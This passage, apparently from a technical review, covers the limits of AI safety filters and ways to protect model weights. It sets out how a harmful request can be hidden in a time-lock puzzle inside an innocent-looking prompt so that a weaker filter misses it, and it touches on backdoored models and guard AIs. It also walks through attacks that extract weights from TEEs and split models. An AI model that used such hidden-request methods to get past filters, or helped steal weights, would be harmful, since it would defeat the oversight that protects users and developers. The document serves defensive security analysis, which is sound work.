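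Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a program like this. They are interested in a model that learns by itself to behave well in training and badly elsewhere, without an attacker applying iO. They still worry that trained networks are informally obfuscated, since researchers find them so hard to reverse-engineer. But a developer who trained the model also has its training data and a record of how the weights changed, which someone who downloads the finished model usually lacks. In their construction, similar extra information would be decisive, because a defender with the original key K could check the answer to x* directly. Christiano and colleagues also leave open whether efficient defences exist for circuits with few layers.

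### Filters weaker than the model

Companies that keep their weights private often screen prompts with a separate filter, which must use little compute because it runs on every request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no such filter can catch every harmful prompt. The attacker in their theorem needs no access to the weights.

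The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard puzzle, the creator multiplies two secret primes to get n and picks a number r. The solver has to square r t times in a row and find the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, the solver has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The creator can use the primes to take a shortcut.

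Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, and r is 2. Squaring r ten times modulo n gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's author knows the primes and can instead reduce the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 to its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. In a real puzzle t, the number of squarings, might be in the billions, and the shortcut would still take a fraction of a second.

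In the theorem, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the puzzle's solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker uses those bits in place of the random choices a simple language model makes when it writes an innocent prompt. The result reads like any other innocent prompt and is practically as likely to appear. The main model recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

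The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- There are a great many different innocent prompts, and the filter must let most of them through.
- The model is one that decodes and obeys hidden requests.

Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof is contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract. Their theorem has the same logical form as the one about obfuscation. It shows that no filter design works for every model, which leaves open whether any existing model is impossible to filter. In practice the danger is similar but milder, since a capable model may correctly interpret a disguised request that a small filter misses.

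If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no efficient filter works, even one that runs for longer than the model. This stronger result assumes only that one-way functions exist. It would apply to a model whose supplier had planted a backdoor.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check a model's answers. The proof defines an answer as harmful if it contains a message locked in a puzzle too long for any efficient filter to solve. This result is less worrying because a reader with ordinary computing power couldn't unlock the message either.

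Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside a model, and that "black-box access to the LLM will not suffice". They apply this conclusion to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to guard powerful AI agents with a separate AI that explains the world but pursues no goals. Bengio and his coauthors already accept that the guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a guard would still use the untrusted system.

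Their question applies more strongly to a model nobody trusts than to the usual commercial case, in which a company trusts its model reasonably well and worries mainly about its users. Such a company can afford to run a second full-sized model to filter the riskiest requests, and the main theorem does not cover a filter that powerful. The company can also monitor the model's internal values, where the decrypted request would have to appear before the model could answer it. Both measures require the company to run the model itself.

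## Keeping the weights out of reach with hardware, split models and encryption

The impossibility theorem covers only complete programs, so a developer can avoid it by withholding something the model needs to run. The withheld part can be kept in a sealed chip, on a server or behind a cryptographic key. Users then have black-box access, or gray-box access if something leaks. This protection depends on an added assumption, such as that nobody can open the chip.

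Even if the assumption holds, users can still distil the model's answers and search for crafted inputs.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the machine's owner from reading its contents. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the chip encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operating system never has, and it detects tampering. It also issues an attestation, a signed report of the software it loaded. A developer can send out an encrypted model and release the decryption key only to machines whose attestation shows a genuine chip running approved software.

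Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data between the main processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The later B100 encrypts both. Confidential mode reduced the H100's throughput by about 4 to 8 percent, mostly because of the encrypted transfers and a delay each time the GPU starts a task. TEEs therefore slow a model down far less than any other method here except ordinary hosting.

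A TEE stops the machine's owner from reading the weights, and from modifying them if the approved software offers no way to. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that attestation proves which code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct. A serving program with a bug that exposed the weights would still pass attestation.

### How attackers get into TEEs

In 2025 researchers published *TEE.fail* and Battering RAM, two physical attacks on server TEEs. Both use an interposer, a device that sits between a computer's memory modules and their slots. The *TEE.fail* interposer costs under $1,000 to build from ordinary parts, according to The Hacker News (2025).

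The attacks work because current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. Suppose a program reads a secret key bit by bit, writing 5 to the same address for each 0 and 9 for each 1. If 5 always encrypts to 83 and 9 to 17, someone who records 83, 17, 17, 83 knows that the bits are 0110 or 1001 without decrypting anything. *TEE.fail* records memory traffic in this way. Battering RAM instead makes several addresses lead to the same memory location.

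*TEE.fail* extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports. The paper also used the keys against Nvidia's system, running GPU workloads that passed attestation without any TEE protection. A developer who relied on attestation would send the decryption key to an ordinary computer, whose owner could then copy the weights.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix this. A fix would require new memory-encryption hardware. An older Intel design for consumer machines resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write.

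AMD's threat model helps explain the manufacturers' position. It treats the cloud company's software as untrusted but assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine won't attack the chip or its memory. That may be reasonable for a guarded data centre, where *TEE Anchor* also predicts these attacks would be harder. The assumption doesn't help a developer who ships a model to the public, because whoever hosts the machine may be the attacker.

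Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. It runs the attacker's code on the chip's small security processor, then reads out the secret seed used to derive the chip's attestation keys. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights directly by watching encrypted memory.

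### Splitting the model

Phones and laptops often have TEEs, but these have too little protected memory for a large model. So researchers have tried to protect only a small part of the model and leave the rest in ordinary memory.

NNSplitter, a 2023 scheme, alters a few hundred of an image classifier's 11 million weights and keeps the correct values in the TEE. The accuracy of the model outside the TEE falls to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. But an attacker may be able to repair the model if it is a fine-tuned version of a public one, as many private models are, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If nearly all the weights are within 0.01 of the public model's and a few differ by 0.3, the attacker can replace those few with the public values.

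In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), Ziqi Zhang and colleagues attacked split models more generally. They replaced the layers an attacker can't see with those of a public model, then trained the result on a small amount of data. This produced a much better copy of the model than queries alone against many existing schemes.

Disguising the open weights doesn't necessarily prevent such attacks. Suppose a public model has a neuron with weights (3, 4), the private version has (3.1, 3.9), and the developer multiplies the private weights by a secret factor of 5 to get (15.5, 19.5). The resulting vector still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4), with a cosine similarity of 0.9996. The attacker can therefore match the two neurons, compare the lengths of their weight vectors to estimate the factor as 4.98, and recover (3.11, 3.91), which is close to the private weights. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao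 and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack based on similarity search exposed serious flaws in earlier schemes of this kind.

Their own scheme, Amulet, disguises each weight matrix W by multiplying it on both sides by secret random matrices:

W̃ = P·W·Q

The user's GPU holds W̃ and the TEE holds P and Q. Using single numbers instead of matrices, let W be 3, P be 4 and Q be 2, so W̃ is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. For an input of 10, the TEE divides by Q and passes 5 to the GPU. The GPU returns 24 × 5 = 120, and the TEE divides by P to get 30, which is 3 × 10. With full matrices, the masks mix all the rows and columns, which removes the directions that a similarity attack compares. Steps such as ReLU need a more complicated disguise.

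Amulet uses the TEE only twice per inference, once to mask the input and once to unmask the output. Mao and colleagues tested it on models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as it did without protection, but was eight to nine times faster than running the whole model inside the TEE. The loss of accuracy was negligible. They also prove that an attacker can learn nothing about the original weights from the disguised model. The proof assumes that the attacker can't see inside the TEE, so a successful attack on the chip would expose the masks, which the attacker could use to recover the whole model.

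Once an Amulet model is set up, the developer's server has no part in inference, so nothing limits the user's queries.

### Keeping one part on a server

Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, put the protected part on a secure server instead. They divide selected weight matrices into a sum:

W·x = A·x + B·x

The server keeps A, which contains the few most important components, and the user's machine gets B and does most of the computation. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full multiplication takes about 16.8 million individual products. If A has ten components, the server needs only about 82,000, or 0.5% as many.

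If the server sent A·x to the user, the user could collect enough examples to solve for A, so the server adds random noise to what it sends. For example, to have the user's machine compute 3 × 5 without revealing the 5, the server adds 20 to the 5 and sends 25. The machine returns 75, and the server subtracts 3 × 20 = 60, which it computed in advance, to get 15. The real protocol uses arithmetic in which the masked numbers are uniformly random, so they reveal nothing about the hidden ones.

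Refael and colleagues report no loss of accuracy and little effect on speed. The speed will depend on the connection, since the two machines have to exchange messages partway through the model. If they had to do this at 32 layers and each exchange took 20 milliseconds, every token would take at least 0.64 seconds longer.

Their definition of a safe split closely resembles virtual black-box security. An attacker who has the open part and can query the model must not be able to build a much better copy than an attacker who can only query it. The masking protects the messages, but it can't ensure that B is useless by itself. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that every large language model has a safe split. To support this, they fine-tune the open part and find that it recovers only some of the original performance. A public base model could give an attacker a much better starting point.

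The server gives the developer more control over how the model is used than Amulet does, because the user's part can't produce the full model's answers alone.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version hides a digit m with a secret key s, a random public number a and a small random error e:

b = a·s + 100·m + e, keeping only the last three digits

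The encryption of m is the pair (a, b). With s = 123, a user might encrypt the digits 3 and 2 as (7, 163) and (4, 691), using errors of 2 and −1. To apply a neuron with weights 2 and 1, the server doubles the first pair and adds the second, which gives (18, 17) modulo 1000. The user subtracts 18 × 123 from 17 modulo 1000 and gets 803. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 800, which represents 8, the value of 2 × 3 + 1 × 2.

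This key is far too short to be secure, but real schemes also rely on small errors to make the key hard to find. The errors grow with each operation, so a long calculation needs a computationally intensive step now and then to reduce them. Functions like ReLU also need approximations that use only addition and multiplication.

What the encryption protects depends on who holds the key. Usually the user holds it, and the encryption protects the user's input from the company running the model. The weights stay readable on the company's server, as they do in an ordinary chat service. Refael and colleagues note that most work on encrypted inference aims to protect data this way and was not designed to protect weights.

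The developer could instead encrypt the weights, keep the key and let users run the encrypted model on their own machines. The answers would also come out encrypted, so users would have to send each one back for the developer to decrypt. The developer would see every answer and would have to make sure that it was an answer, because a cheating user could send back an encrypted weight instead.

Secure multiparty computation can protect both the weights and the input by splitting every number into shares held by different servers. For example, with arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits, a weight of 7 could become 52 on one server and 55 on another. Each share looks random by itself, but together they add up to 107, which leaves 7. The servers can add shared numbers separately but have to exchange messages to multiply them. The weights and input stay secret only as long as the servers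 don't pool their shares.

Both methods are very slow for language models. In *THOR* (2024), Jungho Moon and colleagues used homomorphic encryption to run BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights, on a 128-token text. This took about ten minutes on one GPU. In *PUMA* (2023), Ye Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B with multiparty computation at about five minutes per token, so a 200-token reply would take nearly 17 hours. Methods faster than these two have followed, but ordinary inference takes only a fraction of a second per token.

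### The November 2026 lattice results

Most homomorphic encryption relies on learning with errors (LWE) or related lattice problems. Many schemes use Ring-LWE, a version whose extra algebraic structure makes calculations faster. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of structure.

Anthropic had shown its results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), they write that the algorithm attacks some versions of Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time. Apart from smaller factors, its running time is

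n^(poly(k)·log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. To see how slowly such a cost grows, take n^(log₂ n). When n goes from 1,024 to 2,048, this rises from 2^100 to 2^121, whereas 2^n would rise from 2^1,024 to 2^2,048. Making the blocks larger therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

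So the results bear on an assumption behind much homomorphic encryption, but they don't provide a practical way to break it. CIRG did not discuss homomorphic encryption. Its cost estimates cover two US standards for post-quantum cryptography, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The new attack is far slower against these standards than older attacks are, and it would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break even their smallest versions.

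These estimates don't carry over directly to homomorphic encryption. The standards keep n at 256 and add blocks for more security, while homomorphic schemes commonly use a single block with n in the thousands or tens of thousands. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that details such as the size of the errors strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Someone would have to estimate the difficulty of an attack on each homomorphic scheme separately.

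Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In a later update, reproduced in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he stressed that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the number of blocks. That growth gives little reassurance about schemes with only one block.

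Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence in favor of systems based on unstructured lattices. Homomorphic encryption can also use unstructured lattices, but this makes it even slower. CIRG also mentions separate, slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and follow from a recent OpenAI result.

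### Keeping the weights at home

The simplest option is custody, which means keeping the weights on servers the developer controls. This adds no overhead to inference, but it also assumes that nobody will break in, bribe an employee or carry the file out.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each level should withstand. The budgets given for these attackers are rough upper limits for one operation.

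| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended these levels to the techniques behind AI models. They think most leading developers may already have the measures needed at the lowest levels and could probably start on level 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 would involve steps such as isolated, shielded facilities and vetting staff to government standards. Some of these steps may be impossible without government help.

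This judgement concerns secret techniques, which leak through conversations and documents. Weights should be easier to protect because a company can keep them on a few secured servers. The assessment is based on expert opinion and published work, not an audit of any laboratory. It is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' doubt that AI data centres could stop the best-resourced attackers.

Keeping weights secure also depends on cryptography whenever they travel between data centres. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years early. TEEs will need a similar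 change, since AMD signs its attestations with ECDSA, an older method that the new standards are meant to replace.

### What happens when an assumption fails

Since no developer can recall leaked weights, most failures are reversible only if the developer discovers the flaw before an attacker uses it.

| Method | What the attacker starts with | What has to hold | What failure exposes | What the developer can still do |
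|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE in a data centre | Queries, or control of the host's software | The chip is sound and its host honest | All the weights | Replace the chips before a theft |
| Amulet on a user's device | Masked weights | The chip resists its owner | All the weights | Nothing for copies already sent |
| SLIP | Most of each split matrix | The server is secure and the open part of little use | All the weights, or a repaired model | Secure or shut down the server, but not recall the open part |
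| Multiparty computation | At most the shares of the servers it controls | The servers don't collude | Weights and inputs | Change servers before they collude |
| Homomorphic encryption, user's key | Encrypted inputs | The lattice problem is hard and the key stays secret | The user's inputs | Nothing for recorded inputs |
| Homomorphic encryption, developer's key | Encrypted weights | The same | All the weights | Nothing for copies already sent |
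| Custody | Queries | The company's security holds | All the weights | Close the gap before a theft |

An attacker who already has a complete disguised copy of the weights can wait for a way to read it. Suppose a developer sends out encrypted weights in 2027 and someone breaks the encryption in 2032. Everyone who kept the file can then read it, even if the developer switched to better encryption in 2028. If the weights had stayed on the developer's servers, the 2028 upgrade would have protected them from the 2032 break, provided nobody had stolen or recorded them before the upgrade.
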